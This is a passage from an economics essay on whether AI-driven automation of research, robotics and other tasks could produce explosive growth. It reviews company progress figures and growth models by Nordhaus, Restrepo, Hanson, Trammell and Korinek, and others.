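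Current systems are hard to place on a single scale because the same system can be "AI+" at some tasks and not yet "AI" at others. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems have found better solutions than human experts to a problem in AI safety research, and that in some situations they predict more accurately than experts which research ideas will work. Yet GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks, taken from OpenAI's research, that experienced people can finish in hours or days.

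Chalmers foresaw this problem and restated his argument without a general measure of intelligence. The new version requires an ability that lets systems with more of it create systems with still more. He gave the example of programming. Improving this ability must also improve others that people care about. A system can therefore start a feedback loop while still poor at many things that people do easily. AI research is a likely place for such a loop, since most of the work is digital and many results are easy to measure.

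### From assistant to automated researcher

AI companies now describe the path in terms of this one ability. An assistant answers questions and writes pieces of code while a person directs each step. OpenAI defines the next stage, a "research intern", as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The stage after that is an automated researcher, which would advance the field itself under human supervision. In *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026), Pachocki describes the goal as "a whole research lab in a data center". In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set targets of September 2026 for the intern and March 2028 for the researcher. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had met the target for the intern.

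Reaching the intern stage gives some reason to expect the next one, because intern-level systems speed up the work that produces their successors. But at the next stage a system must also decide what to work on, and doing more assigned tasks does not necessarily teach it to choose them well. In OpenAI's September data, high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of agents' output, and people set the research priorities. Speeding up one part of the work also moves the delay to another part. According to The Decoder, human review of code has already become the new bottleneck at Anthropic.

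The companies have published several measures of their progress. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of the code that Anthropic approved rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Writing code is only part of research, so Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also estimates how much of the whole process AI leads. In August 2026 its model Claude led an estimated 26% of the company's AI research and development work, with people supervising at a high level, up from about 1% early in the year. Anthropic produced this figure by having its own models rate the work. A model may rate other models' work too generously or miss decisions that people made in conversation, and these errors could change as the rating model changes. The rise is probably too large to come only from the ratings, but the exact level is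 less reliable. Outsiders can check little of this. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

OpenAI's September post reported that by mid-August, AI agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in its research organization. The ratio counts running time whether or not the agent succeeds at its task, so it measures how much work people hand over. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* rightly warns against reading it as the number of researchers that agents could replace.

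The post also measured how often agents succeeded at tasks researchers had given them. An AI classifier estimated how long each task would have taken a person and judged whether the agent had succeeded, excluding uncertain cases. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but over half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

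OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* post (2026), from November, gives a stricter figure. The company estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of delegated two-to-four-hour research tasks with no human help, up from 23% in March. Researchers chose which tasks to delegate, so the figure doesn't cover work they kept for themselves. It could also fall while agents improve if researchers delegate harder work. The figure is an average, and success rates varied widely between kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs but failed at about 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models.

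Doubling an agent's success rate can much more than double the time it saves. Suppose a researcher delegates a three-hour task to an agent, spends half an hour checking the result, and does the whole task personally if the agent failed. At a 23% success rate, the task takes 2.8 hours of the researcher's time on average, a saving of 6%. At 46%, it takes 2.1 hours, a saving of 29%. The half hour is invented, but any fixed checking time has this effect. The effect may help explain why use grew so quickly. The median OpenAI researcher used about $600 worth of AI a day in mid-August, at customer prices, and $2,400 in October.

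The 46% figure also helps us judge roughly how far away the next stage is. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed measuring a system by its "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete with a 50% success rate. The horizon for unaided agents on OpenAI's own research work in October was therefore around two to four hours, or slightly less. The horizon is much longer on METR's test tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model from another company, could work for at least 16 hours, near the limit of what the tests could measure. Part of this gap may come from differences between the models and in how people estimated the times, but real research tasks are also less tidy than test tasks and depend more on unwritten knowledge.

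Chan and colleagues mention tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long research projects by mid-2028. A three-month project is about 500 hours of work. To reach 500 hours by mid-2028, the horizon would have to double every five months if it was 16 hours in June 2026, or in under three months for 20 months if it was three hours in October 2026.

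## The tasks beyond computation that AI would have to perform

Most of the economy, unlike AI research, is not mostly digital work. Nordhaus argued that better computers would lead to a singularity only if AI could "encompass all human activities". By 2017 computers could add numbers, solve equations, play chess and interpret speech, but Nordhaus pointed out that AI would also have to "lay hands on patients", read bedtime stories to children and select presidential candidates.

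Faster chips alone would not enable AI to take over nursing, reading to a child, or voting. Nursing requires a body with skilled hands. A machine can read a story aloud, but the child may want a parent to do it. Voting requires a right that no machine has been given. Because the obstacles to automation differ between tasks, they would need different remedies.

| Why the task resists | Examples | What could change this |
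|---|---|---|
| It needs a body | Nursing, plumbing, sorting parts in a factory | Cheap and reliable robots |
| The world responds at its own pace | Drug trials, plant breeding | Better simulations, more trials at once |
| Nobody can write down how to do it | Managing a team, choosing a research question | Machines that learn from examples |
| People want a human, or the law requires one | Sport, therapy, courts | New tastes or new laws |

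Many jobs involve several of these obstacles at once. A surgeon needs steady hands, good judgement and a licence, so a robot with perfect hands would still need the other two.

### Why the last task matters

In Nordhaus's aircraft example, removing the last pilot matters far more than removing the one before. The same is true of tasks in any job that consists of several. Suppose a job has ten tasks that take a worker an hour each. Automating the first saves one hour in ten, so the worker completes 11% more jobs. Automating the ninth leaves one hour of work instead of two, which doubles output. Once the tenth is automated, output no longer depends on the number of workers. Small gains from early automation are therefore weak evidence about the gains from full automation.

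Automating the last tasks can take a very long time. Airliners in the 1940s often had a cockpit crew of five, including a navigator and a radio operator. By the 1980s new models needed only two pilots, and they still carry two, although autopilots do most of the flying. Regulators require both, and many passengers might not board without them. Even a pilotless aircraft would need fuel, runways and mechanics, so one of these would limit flights instead. How much a single remaining task holds back the whole economy depends on the elasticity of substitution, which is how easily people can get what they want in another way.

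### Physical work and Moravec's paradox

In *Mind Children*, Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, but could hardly match a one-year-old at seeing and moving around. Researchers call this pattern, in which skills that people find effortless often take far more computation than skills they find hard, Moravec's paradox. He explained that evolution had refined sight and movement over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent and comparatively simple for a machine. Machines could do arithmetic, for example, long before they could clear a table. Nordhaus describes the "lightning calculators" of the nineteenth century, people who were in great demand because they could add several columns of figures at once. Calculating machines replaced them from around 1900.

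In *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, Bara (2025) estimates that a language model such as GPT-4 needs 10^11 to 10^13 operations a second for reasoning, while a robot needs 10^15 to 10^18 to handle objects or find its way around. At the H100's speed and its March 2026 rent, the computation for an hour of a robot's work would cost between $2.35 and $2,350, not counting the robot. Nearly all hourly wages in rich countries fall within that range.

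If physical work stays difficult for machines, the usual ranking of jobs could reverse. Nordhaus imagines computers diagnosing patients while people hook up the monitors, and skilled workers giving up their professions to become "unskilled apprentices to computers".

Robots made rapid but uneven progress in 2026. Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2, a model that controls robots, in July and version 2.5 in November. The table gives some of the company's own test results. The July results come from Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, and the November results come from 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), a Chinese technology report.

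| Task | Model | Success rate | Older model's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unscrew a light bulb | Gemini Robotics 2 | 92% | |
| Screw in a light bulb | Gemini Robotics 2 | 36% | |
| Pick something up from a table | Gemini Robotics 2 | 68% | |
| Pick something up from the floor | Gemini Robotics 2 | 46% | |
| Tie a rubbish bag | Gemini Robotics 2 | 44% | |
| Close a toolbox lid | Gemini Robotics 2.5 | 93% | 0% |
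| Take down a hanging mug and put it on a table | Gemini Robotics 2.5 | 75% | 29% |
| Sweep rubbish into a dustpan | Gemini Robotics 2.5 | 52% | 0% |

Screwing in a bulb is hardly more difficult for a person than unscrewing it, but the robot's success rates on the two tasks differed widely, perhaps because only screwing it in requires lining up the thread. The July and November figures are not comparable. DeepMind reported 32% for a dustpan task in July, but the older model scored 0% on one in November, so the tasks, the robots or the models must have differed.

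Version 2.5 also did well in a real workplace. According to *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), Apollo 2 humanoid robots worked on active Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. They picked metal brackets out of bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them, with a 96% success rate. A separate AI model kept track of the whole job while version 2.5 moved the arms and hands. This was a proof of concept, and Google did not disclose how many attempts the robots made, how long the trial lasted or how fast the lines ran.

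A 4% failure rate is high for a factory. If that rate applies to each bracket and a set contains 20 brackets, a robot would complete only 44% of sets without an error. Sorting brackets is also far more repetitive than the work of a nurse or plumber, who may face a new situation in every room.

Slow progress in robotics could keep growth below explosive rates by spreading the gains from automation over a long period. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, give the example of a ten-thousandfold rise in output over 80 years, or 12% a year. They find that long a delay implausible and consider 30 to 40 years about the slowest possible, which would mean growth of 26% to 36% a year for the same rise. Their threshold for explosive growth is 30%, so whether growth would count as explosive depends on a few years' difference in the delay and on whether output would rise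 ten-thousandfold.

### Experiments and judgement

Some research depends on physical processes that take time. A trial that measures whether patients survive for five years takes at least five years, however capable the AI that designed it. Robots can take over some of the manual work, and 凤凰网 lists transferring liquids with a pipette among the tasks in DeepMind's tests, but cells still grow at their own pace. If each round of research takes ten years and doubles the level of technology, technology improves by 7% a year. To reach 20% a year, each round would have to multiply the level of technology more than sixfold.

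AI could learn more from each round of experiments by choosing better ones, running many at once, or replacing some with simulations. Simulation works best where scientists already know the underlying laws. A simulated patient includes only known biology, and trials are often run to discover more. Running experiments in parallel helps less when each one depends on the previous result.

Judgement looks like a weaker barrier than it once did, because machine learning systems learn skills from examples and nobody has to write the rules. This makes Nordhaus's 2017 argument that non-routine tasks are harder to program much weaker. He quoted the economist David Autor, who defined routine tasks as those that "follow an exhaustive set of rules", such as bookkeeping. Computers took over these tasks, but programmers could not write software for recognizing a face or managing a team, because nobody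 can state the full rules for doing so.

Judgement is still hard for AI to learn where feedback is slow. Jones observes that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people must still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. It may take years to learn whether a research programme was the right choice, so machines have few clear examples to learn from. But people's lead is shrinking, since AI systems can sometimes predict better than experts which research ideas will work.

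### Roles that people reserve for people

People sometimes pay for a service because a human performs it. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that top chess players still make money at tournaments because spectators want to watch people, even though chess programs have been better than any human for decades. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, make the same point about athletes, whose struggle is part of what the audience pays for. Many people may also prefer human therapists or teachers.

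In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) doubts that much of this preference would remain if machines were far better. He imagines an AI therapist that is always available, knows the patient perfectly and never gets tired, and asks whether anyone would still insist on a human. He also asks whether parents would keep a sick child away from a better AI doctor. The medical example is persuasive because patients mostly want to get well. But chess shows that the preference doesn't always fade, since spectators still prefer to watch people even though machines already play much better.

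Erdil and Besiroglu estimate how much this preference could limit growth. In their pessimistic case, people insist on humans for a quarter of all tasks, other goods are poor substitutes for these (an elasticity of substitution of one third), and machines make everything else extremely abundant. Output still rises eightfold. The abundance alone doubles it, and workers moving from the automated tasks to the remaining quarter raise it another fourfold. Spread over ten years, this would mean growth of 23% a year, but over thirty years only 7%. With the values they consider more realistic, a tenth of tasks and an elasticity of about 0.7, output rises roughly three-thousandfold. They therefore think it very unlikely that a preference for human service would prevent explosive growth.

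However, the share of tasks that people reserve for each other might grow from a tenth today to a quarter or more in a much richer economy. Thompson and colleagues note that as people get richer, they shift their spending towards healthcare, education and entertainment. Many of them want a human in these areas.

Laws could also reserve tasks for people, for example by banning AI from courtrooms and hospitals unless a human supervises it. Companies that don't trust their AI systems might keep people in charge of important decisions. Nordhaus expects humans to keep at least the job of working out how to protect people from the machines. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that governments could keep strict rules in place for decades when breaking them would be so profitable. They point out that England banned machinery exports and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution, but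 smugglers still took machines and blueprints abroad.

The comparison is imperfect because a smuggled machine had to get past customs only once, whereas a rule that a doctor must approve every prescription applies every day. Doctors also have an interest in keeping the rule. The longer each approval takes, the more the rule would hold back output. A doctor can supervise about 50 cases a day at ten minutes each, or almost 3,000 at ten seconds each.

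### Bottleneck and accessory work

AI may not have to do everything on Nordhaus's list. Restrepo divides work by whether growth depends on it. Work is a bottleneck if unlimited growth in output requires unlimited growth in either the amount of that work or the value of a little more of it. Work is accessory (Restrepo later called it "supplementary") if output can keep growing while both stay bounded. His examples of bottlenecks include feeding and sheltering people, producing energy, maintaining infrastructure and advancing science. His examples of possible accessory tasks include crafts, literature, hospitality, customer support and the work of judges. Telling bedtime stories would presumably be accessory too. The boundary depends on what people want in the future and which problems they face, so nobody can draw it with confidence now.

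Restrepo assumes that AI can do any kind of work with a finite amount of computation, and that the supply of compute grows without limit. He counts the energy that machines use for physical work as part of this supply. Machines then end up doing every kind of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people. For example, if only humans farmed, the supply of food would stay fixed while everything else became more plentiful. Food would become ever more valuable, and eventually it would be worthwhile to move computing power into farming.

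Comparative advantage might not protect the farmers if one trading partner is far larger than the other. Two countries gain from trade when each concentrates on what it does relatively well, but in this case the larger partner has to produce both goods because the small one cannot supply enough.

Accessory work can stay with people forever. A worker's wage cannot exceed the cost of the computation that would replace them. But if the wage is low enough, replacing them is never worthwhile, because the same computation earns more in bottleneck work. Output grows as fast as compute, and workers' share of income falls towards zero. Fortune (2026) reported that Restrepo's paper argues that AI will never take over most human work, but the paper only calls it an "intriguing possibility" that much of today's work may stay with people.

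Thompson and colleagues think the requirement could be weaker still. AI would only have to master some set of tasks large enough for output to grow without limit, even if it could never do the rest. This makes athletes and bedtime stories much less of a problem for believers in a singularity. But both papers define their terms by what happens in the infinite long run, so we can infer little from them about how fast growth would be. Work that is accessory in this sense could still slow economic growth for decades.

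### When a physical bottleneck keeps people in work

Restrepo's conclusion depends on every task having a finite cost. Bara keeps the rest of the model but lets some physical tasks be impossible to automate. In his version, output is

Y = A × C^(1−b) × P^b,

where C is cognitive work, P is physical work and b is a number between zero and one. If machines do all the cognitive work but cannot do the physical work at any price, workers keep a share b of national income for ever, however much compute grows. People also keep some of the physical work if compute has a ceiling and replacing the workers in an essential task would take more than the whole supply.

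One of these two conditions has to hold. Bara says Restrepo assumes that all tasks cost the same to automate, but Restrepo's model allows the costs to differ. A high but finite cost only delays automation.

The length of the delay is very uncertain. In Bara's numerical example, compute grows by 22% a year, and machines could take over the cognitive work after 11.5 years and the physical work after 92. The example seems to mix up its units. It starts with 10^22 operations a year, but the same paper puts the world's AI capacity at about 10^22 operations a second, over 30 million times as much. It also assumes only half a million workers. With the capacity corrected and 3.5 billion workers, all doing physical work, machines could take over that work after 50 years, or after 14 if compute doubled every year.

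A ceiling on compute would make a permanent difference only if it were fairly low. At Bara's highest figure of 10^18 operations a second for each worker, replacing 3.5 billion people at once would take about 350,000 times the world's present AI capacity. Restrepo cites a long-run estimate of 10^54 operations a second, vastly more than this would require.

An infinite cost is also hard to defend for physical work. Human bodies do this work on a few hundred watts, so no law of nature rules out doing it at a finite cost. Sport is a better example of a task that can't be automated, because no amount of computation turns a machine into a human athlete, but it is hard to argue that economic growth depends on it. Bara's argument works only if some task is both impossible to automate and essential for growth, and most of the usual examples meet only one of these conditions.

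Keeping people in work would not necessarily stop growth either. If b is one half and compute grows by 20% a year, output in Bara's model grows by 10% a year, even with a fixed number of workers who never become more productive. That is half the rate under full automation, but five times the historical 2%. Growth would be much slower if cognitive work were a poorer substitute for physical work than this formula assumes.

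### The race between automation and new tasks

The list of tasks is changing. In a model that Nordhaus discusses, Restrepo and his fellow economist Daron Acemoglu describe two kinds of innovation that compete. Automation moves existing tasks from people to machines, while other inventions create new, more complex tasks that people do better than machines. If machines take over 4% of people's tasks each year and new tasks replace them at the same rate, people never run out of work, even though machines eventually do almost everything on the original list. If automation speeds up to 8% a year while new tasks still appear at 4%, the number of human tasks halves in about 17 years.

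In the model, automation and the invention of new tasks for people can stay in balance. Automation makes labour cheaper, which weakens the incentive to automate more and strengthens the incentive to invent such tasks. But if machines cost little enough compared with wages, firms eventually automate everything. Ever cheaper computation pushes the economy towards that outcome.

Nordhaus replies that superintelligent machines would take over the work of automating tasks, which people have done so far, and that automation would then outpace the creation of new tasks. He calls this highly speculative. The machines might also invent new tasks faster, but this would help human workers only if they were better than machines at those tasks, at least for a while. There is less reason to expect that advantage once machines can learn unfamiliar work as quickly as people can.

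Nordhaus gave writing code in Julia, a programming language from 2012, as one example of a new human task, but AI already writes most of Anthropic's code. If each new kind of work is done only by people for a shorter time than the last, automation is outpacing the creation of new human tasks.

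## Nordhaus's model: when information capital takes over production

Herbert Simon expected computers to master every human task, yet he thought growth would continue at close to its old pace. Langlois (2002) traces his economic reasoning to 1960, when he used comparative advantage to argue that people and machines suit different tasks because they think so differently. That suggests a new division of work, with plenty left for people to do.

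Simon's 1965 book, *The Shape of Automation*, also contains an argument about prices. Suppose a dollar's worth of goods takes 70 cents of labour and 30 cents of capital. A new machine lets firms use 10% less labour, so the cost falls to 93 cents. Firms then compete for workers and funds, which pushes up wages, interest rates or both until the cost is a dollar again. Simon thought savers would supply more capital whenever interest rates rose, which would keep rates steady, so almost the whole gain would go to wages, which rise by 11% in this example.

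This explains who gains from an improvement, but not how fast improvements add up. According to Nordhaus, Simon wrongly assumed that capital's share of income would stay about the same. If computers can do anything a person can, firms can keep replacing people with them, and capital's share can rise towards one. Aghion and colleagues point out that the same technological progress then produces faster growth. Simon's two predictions are consistent only if something keeps the share from rising. Nordhaus therefore asks when information capital would take over. He looks first at what consumers buy and then at how firms produce.

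### Consumers and the Baumol effect

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol described how stagnant industries can slow a whole economy. A string quartet takes four musicians as long to play as it did two centuries ago, while a factory worker produces many times more. Orchestras must pay enough to keep their musicians from leaving for better-paid work, so concerts become more expensive relative to factory goods. If audiences keep going, concerts take a growing share of spending and average productivity growth slows. Economists call this the Baumol effect, or Baumol's cost disease.

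Nordhaus's version has two goods, information and handicrafts. The ratio of spending on information to spending on handicrafts changes each year by

(σ − 1) × (h₁ − h₂),

where h₁ and h₂ are the rates of productivity growth in information and handicrafts, and σ measures how readily consumers switch between them. Let h₁ be 10% and h₂ zero. If σ is 0.5, the ratio shrinks by 5% a year and total growth sinks towards zero. If σ is 1.25, the ratio rises by 2.5% a year and total growth increases. Nordhaus calls this reverse case "Baumol's cost euphoria".

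Spending shifts toward computers very slowly. Computers made up about 2% of American consumer spending in 2000. With σ at 1.25, the share would reach 2.6% after ten years, which Nordhaus says is almost exactly what happened. This increase adds 0.06 percentage points to annual growth. At the same pace, computers would take about 156 years to reach half of all spending, and the economy would then grow 5% a year.

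Growth could never exceed 10% in this example, because it is an average of 10% and zero. Consumers can shift their spending to the fastest-improving industry, but in this model that doesn't make the industry improve faster. A singularity requires a feedback loop, which Nordhaus finds in production.

### Firms and the three cases

On the production side, Nordhaus uses two inputs. K is information capital, and L is labour, which here stands for everything else as well. Output is

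Y = F(A × K, L),

where A measures how much a unit of information capital can do and rises at a constant rate h. People invest a fixed share s of output in new information capital, and a fraction δ of the existing stock wears out each year, so K grows at the rate s × Y/K − δ. If labour grows at the rate n, output grows at

g = α × (h + growth of K) + (1 − α) × n.

The capital share α now refers only to information capital, and it can change over time. Effective information capital, A × K, outgrows labour in all the cases below. With a constant elasticity of substitution, the ratio α/(1 − α) is proportional to

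(A × K / L)^((σ − 1)/σ),

so σ determines whether the share of information capital falls, holds steady or rises.

**When σ is below one**, the exponent is negative and α shrinks towards zero. Growth falls to n, the growth rate of labour, so output per worker stops rising. Even if computers keep improving forever, labour is so scarce by comparison that the improvements add little to output.

**When σ equals one**, the exponent is zero and α stays constant. Growth settles at n + h × α/(1 − α). If h is 10% and α is one third, information capital adds 5 percentage points to growth. If α is 5%, it adds about half a point.

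**σ above one.** The exponent is positive and α rises towards one. Labour's contribution becomes negligible, and output becomes proportional to A × K. Each unit of information capital then yields more output every year, so Y/K grows at the rate h. Growth tends to

g = h − δ + s × (Y/K)₀ × e^(ht),

where (Y/K)₀ is the ratio of output to capital when this phase begins. The last term grows without limit, so the growth rate does too. But e^(ht) is finite on every date, so this is a Type I explosion and output never becomes infinite.

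To illustrate the pace with invented numbers, suppose information capital already does nearly everything, a unit of it yields half a unit of output a year, people invest a fifth of output, capital wears out at 10% a year and h is 10%. Growth starts at 10%. The last term doubles every seven years, which raises growth to 20% in year 7, 40% in year 14 and 160% in year 28.

The rate of innovation in the model never changes, so the result surprised Nordhaus enough that he checked it with a simulation. Computers improve by 10% a year, far more slowly than they have in reality, and no machine designs a better one. The model reaches a singularity without an intelligence explosion because investment in more computers accelerates growth, as in the machine-only economy described earlier.

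Two of the assumptions look doubtful but matter less than they seem to. The model assumes that every existing computer improves each year, whereas real hardware does not improve after it is made. If only new machines improve, the formula loses the separate h but keeps the term that rises with e^(ht). The model also fixes the share of income that people save. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) lets savers choose, and shows that under standard assumptions about their preferences they would not cut saving fast enough to stop the acceleration. The most important assumption is that σ stays above one for ever, even when labour has become extremely scarce relative to machines.

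### Seventy years to the edge of the chart

In his simulation, Nordhaus keeps labour constant and sets h at 10% and σ at 1.25. Growth passes 20% a year when capital's share of income passes 80%, and exceeds the range of his chart after about 70 years. When capital's share is 80%, capital must be growing by 15% a year, since 0.8 × (10% + 15%) is 20%.

The date depends heavily on σ, and economists' estimates of σ for capital as a whole fall on both sides of one. The table shows the growth in effective information capital needed to raise its share of income from a third to 80%. The last column assumes that this capital grows at a constant 20% a year, continuously compounded.

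| σ | Growth in effective information capital needed | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 times | 21 |
| 1.5 | 512 times | 31 |
| 1.25 | about 33,000 times | 52 |
| 1.1 | about 8.6 billion times | 114 |

An elasticity of 1.1 is hard to distinguish from 1.25 in real data, but it more than doubles the wait. The wait also depends on information capital's starting share of income. A third is roughly the share earned by all capital, including buildings and lorries, and computers and software earn much less. If information capital starts with 5% of income and σ is 1.25, it has to grow by a factor of about 2.5 billion, which takes 108 years at the same pace.

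Wages also soar in the simulation, growing by 200% a year by year 80. Trammell and Korinek give a general rule that if the workforce is constant and only capital improves, wages rise in proportion to output to the power 1/σ. With σ at 1.25, a thousandfold rise in output raises wages about 250-fold, and labour's share of income falls to a quarter of what it was, for example from 67% to 17%. With σ at 5, the same rise in output raises wages only fourfold. If machines are perfect substitutes for people, wages don't rise at all.

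Nordhaus calls the disappearance of labour's share the "euthanasia of the laboring classes", adapting a phrase John Maynard Keynes used about people who live off interest. Workers in this future are well paid but receive only a tiny share of total income, so most people's prospects depend on who owns the capital. Nordhaus also expects interest rates to fall to zero. That seems to contradict his equations, in which each unit of capital yields more every year.

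High wages for everyone also require that computers replace all workers about equally well. In a variant with two kinds of labour, computers are perfect substitutes for unskilled workers but imperfect substitutes for skilled ones. Skilled wages soar as before, while unskilled wages fall along with the price of computers.

### Hanson's machines that first help and then replace

In a 2001 paper, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, the economist Robin Hanson had already modelled an economy in which computers begin as tools and later take people's jobs. Ordinary computers make workers more productive. Machine intelligences can do the same work as people, but nobody builds them until computers are cheap enough for these machines to earn back their cost at the going wage. Until then, wages rise with output per person. Afterwards, workers compete with machines that get cheaper every year,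 and wages fall as fast as computer prices.

In Hanson's example, general technology improves by 1% a year, the population grows by 1.5%, and computer prices halve every two years, which is a fall of about 35% a year. Ordinary capital has an exponent of 0.5 in the production function, labour 0.25 and computers 0.02. Growth before the change is

(1% + 0.25 × 1.5% + 0.02 × 35%) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 4.3%.

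When machines take over the work, labour's 0.25 passes to the computers, and growth becomes

(1% + 0.27 × 35%) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 45%.

The numerator rises fivefold because a quickly improving input has replaced a slowly growing one. The denominator halves, further doubling growth, because the economy can now produce its own workers. Hanson also works out a case in which customers insist on people for some jobs, so labour keeps an exponent of 0.05.

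| | Machines only help | Machines replace everyone | Some jobs stay human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth a year | 4.3% | 45% | 31% |
| Time for output to double | 16 years | 18 months | 27 months |
| Wages | Rise with output per person | Fall with computer prices | Rise with output per person |

If people keep a fifth of labour's old role, growth slows by less than a third, but the result for wages reverses. Growth is constant in all three columns because Hanson assumes that doubling every input raises output by only about 70%. His economy would pass Nordhaus's 20% threshold in a single jump and then stop accelerating.

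The jump looks artificial, so Hanson also spreads jobs along a range by the size of people's advantage over computers. Machines take over the jobs with the smallest advantage first. If people's advantage is three times as large at the 75th percentile as at the 25th, machines could go from doing a quarter of job types to three quarters in four years if output per person grows by 22% a year, or in about six years at an ordinary 2.8%. But a factor of three is small compared with the gap between Bara's estimates of the computation needed for reasoning and for handling objects, which differ by at least a factor of a hundred. With a factor of a thousand and ordinary growth, the same change would take 21 years.

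Another version, in which technology improves with experience, is so sensitive to the exponent on human labour that it is hard to believe. When the exponent drops from 0.25 to 0.241, the economy's doubling time falls from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 steady growth is impossible. Computers have probably already taken over more work than this drop represents, without any such effect. Hanson relied on the versions with steady technological progress, which he considered conservative.

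He later commented on a draft of Nordhaus's paper in a blog post, *Failed Singularity Model*. He accepted that the data contradicted most of the model's predictions, but pointed out that it was "far from the only possible economic model of a singularity" and asked whether anyone could find a simple one that fitted better. His own simplest model avoids those failed predictions because it has computers earning a small, steady share of income, and growth staying constant, until machine intelligence is worth building. Decades of uneventful statistics are therefore consistent with his model but can't provide much evidence for it.

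### Full automation of production

Trammell and Korinek reach a similar conclusion with fewer special assumptions. They suppose that machines can do all the work of producing goods, including more machines, while technology goes on improving at a steady rate. In the simplest case, people and machines are perfect substitutes:

Y = A × K + B × L.

Here A is the yearly output of a unit of machinery, and B is that of a worker. Since machines can multiply and the workforce can't, the first term comes to account for nearly all output, and the growth rate tends toward s × A − δ. Growth is exponential if A is fixed, but the growth rate rises if A rises, as in Nordhaus's model.

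They expect a radical acceleration under almost any standard assumptions, unless people save very little or A is very low. The earlier machine-only example shows the effect of a low A. There, A started at 0.3, roughly what capital in rich countries yields today with people working alongside it, and investment alone gave growth of 1%. With the same saving and wear, growth of 20% needs an A of 1.25, so each machine would have to produce more than its own value every year. If A improved by 5% a year, getting from 0.3 to 1.25 would take 29 years. Trammell and Korinek give a reason to expect such improvement. Once labour no longer holds production back, firms profit most from making machines more productive, so research shifts towards doing that.

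Scarce land and minerals would prevent growth from accelerating endlessly, but growth could still be very fast. Natural resources earn less than 5% of income today. If they keep a 5% share and machines earn the other 95%, the formula g/(1 − α) implies that TFP growth of 1% a year produces output growth of 20%, compared with 1.5% when capital's share is one third. This assumes an elasticity of substitution of one between resources and everything else. If the elasticity were lower, a fixed supply of resources would eventually stop growth.

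The effect on wages is less certain than in Nordhaus's simulation. With a 5% land share and progress only in machines, wages rise if the elasticity of substitution (σ) between people and machines is below 20, and fall if they are perfect substitutes. Wages can also fall because robots compete with workers for equipment. If robots run some factories alone while people use equipment in others, improvements in robots lead investors to move money out of the equipment that makes people productive. If equipment has an exponent of one third in the production function of the factories with workers, and robots improve by 10% a year, wages rise only if workers' productivity grows by more than 5% a year.

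Full automation can arrive even if robots never improve. Suppose a robot able to do any job costs ten times too much to be worth building. Ordinary growth keeps raising wages and the amount of capital per worker, and at 2% a year the robot becomes worthwhile after about 115 years. As in Restrepo's model, a high but finite cost only delays full automation. Trammell and Korinek are less sure whether automating research while people still do the production would have only a moderate effect or a more explosive one.

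### Acceleration when labour and capital are complements

Nordhaus's condition, σ above one, treats the ease of replacing people as a constant. But σ describes an economy with a given set of automated tasks, and more tasks can be automated over time. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) show in *Data-Driven Automation* that this expansion can produce explosive growth even when labour and capital are poor substitutes throughout.

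In their model, each task a person performs produces data that make machines better at that task. For example, a law firm's old cases help train a system for legal work. Machine productivity in a task is proportional to D^η, where D is the accumulated data and η is between zero and one, so each additional batch of data helps less. Firms assign each task to a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper.

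If the tasks are strong complements and machines perform half of them, output still depends on the human half. As more data make machines better at their half, the value of extra machine work falls and wages rise relative to the cost of machines. In Nordhaus's model with σ below one, the process stops there, with computers abundant and nearly worthless. In Farboodi and colleagues' model, people's work also produces data that improve machines at the human tasks, so labour "trains its own replacement". Cheap machines and rising wages then make it profitable to automate one task after another.

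If the capital stock is fixed, the last part of this process is very slow, because the share of tasks that people perform falls as a power of time. Under the simplest such rule, a share that halves between year 10 and year 20 doesn't halve again until year 40. Automation can also advance much faster in a core of industries whose data are useful to one another than in the rest of the economy.

When people can invest in more capital, growth explodes in finite time, which is a stronger result than Nordhaus's. A simplified version shows why. Once machines do nearly everything, output is proportional to D^η × K, where D is data and K is capital. Data accumulate with output, and so does capital if a fixed share of output is invested in it, so D and K stay roughly in proportion. D then grows at a rate proportional to D^(1+η), which means it reaches infinity in finite time for any η above zero. Machines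 improve faster as the economy grows, whereas in Nordhaus's model they improve at a constant rate. The acceleration is gentle if η is small. At η = 0.1, each doubling of D takes 93% as long as the one before.

Wages rise at first and then stagnate, because workers lose more tasks to machines with each gain in productivity. This is the opposite of Nordhaus's result, although machines end up doing almost all the work in both models. The results differ because Nordhaus's workers always have something distinct to offer, while in this model machines can eventually do the same tasks at a falling cost.

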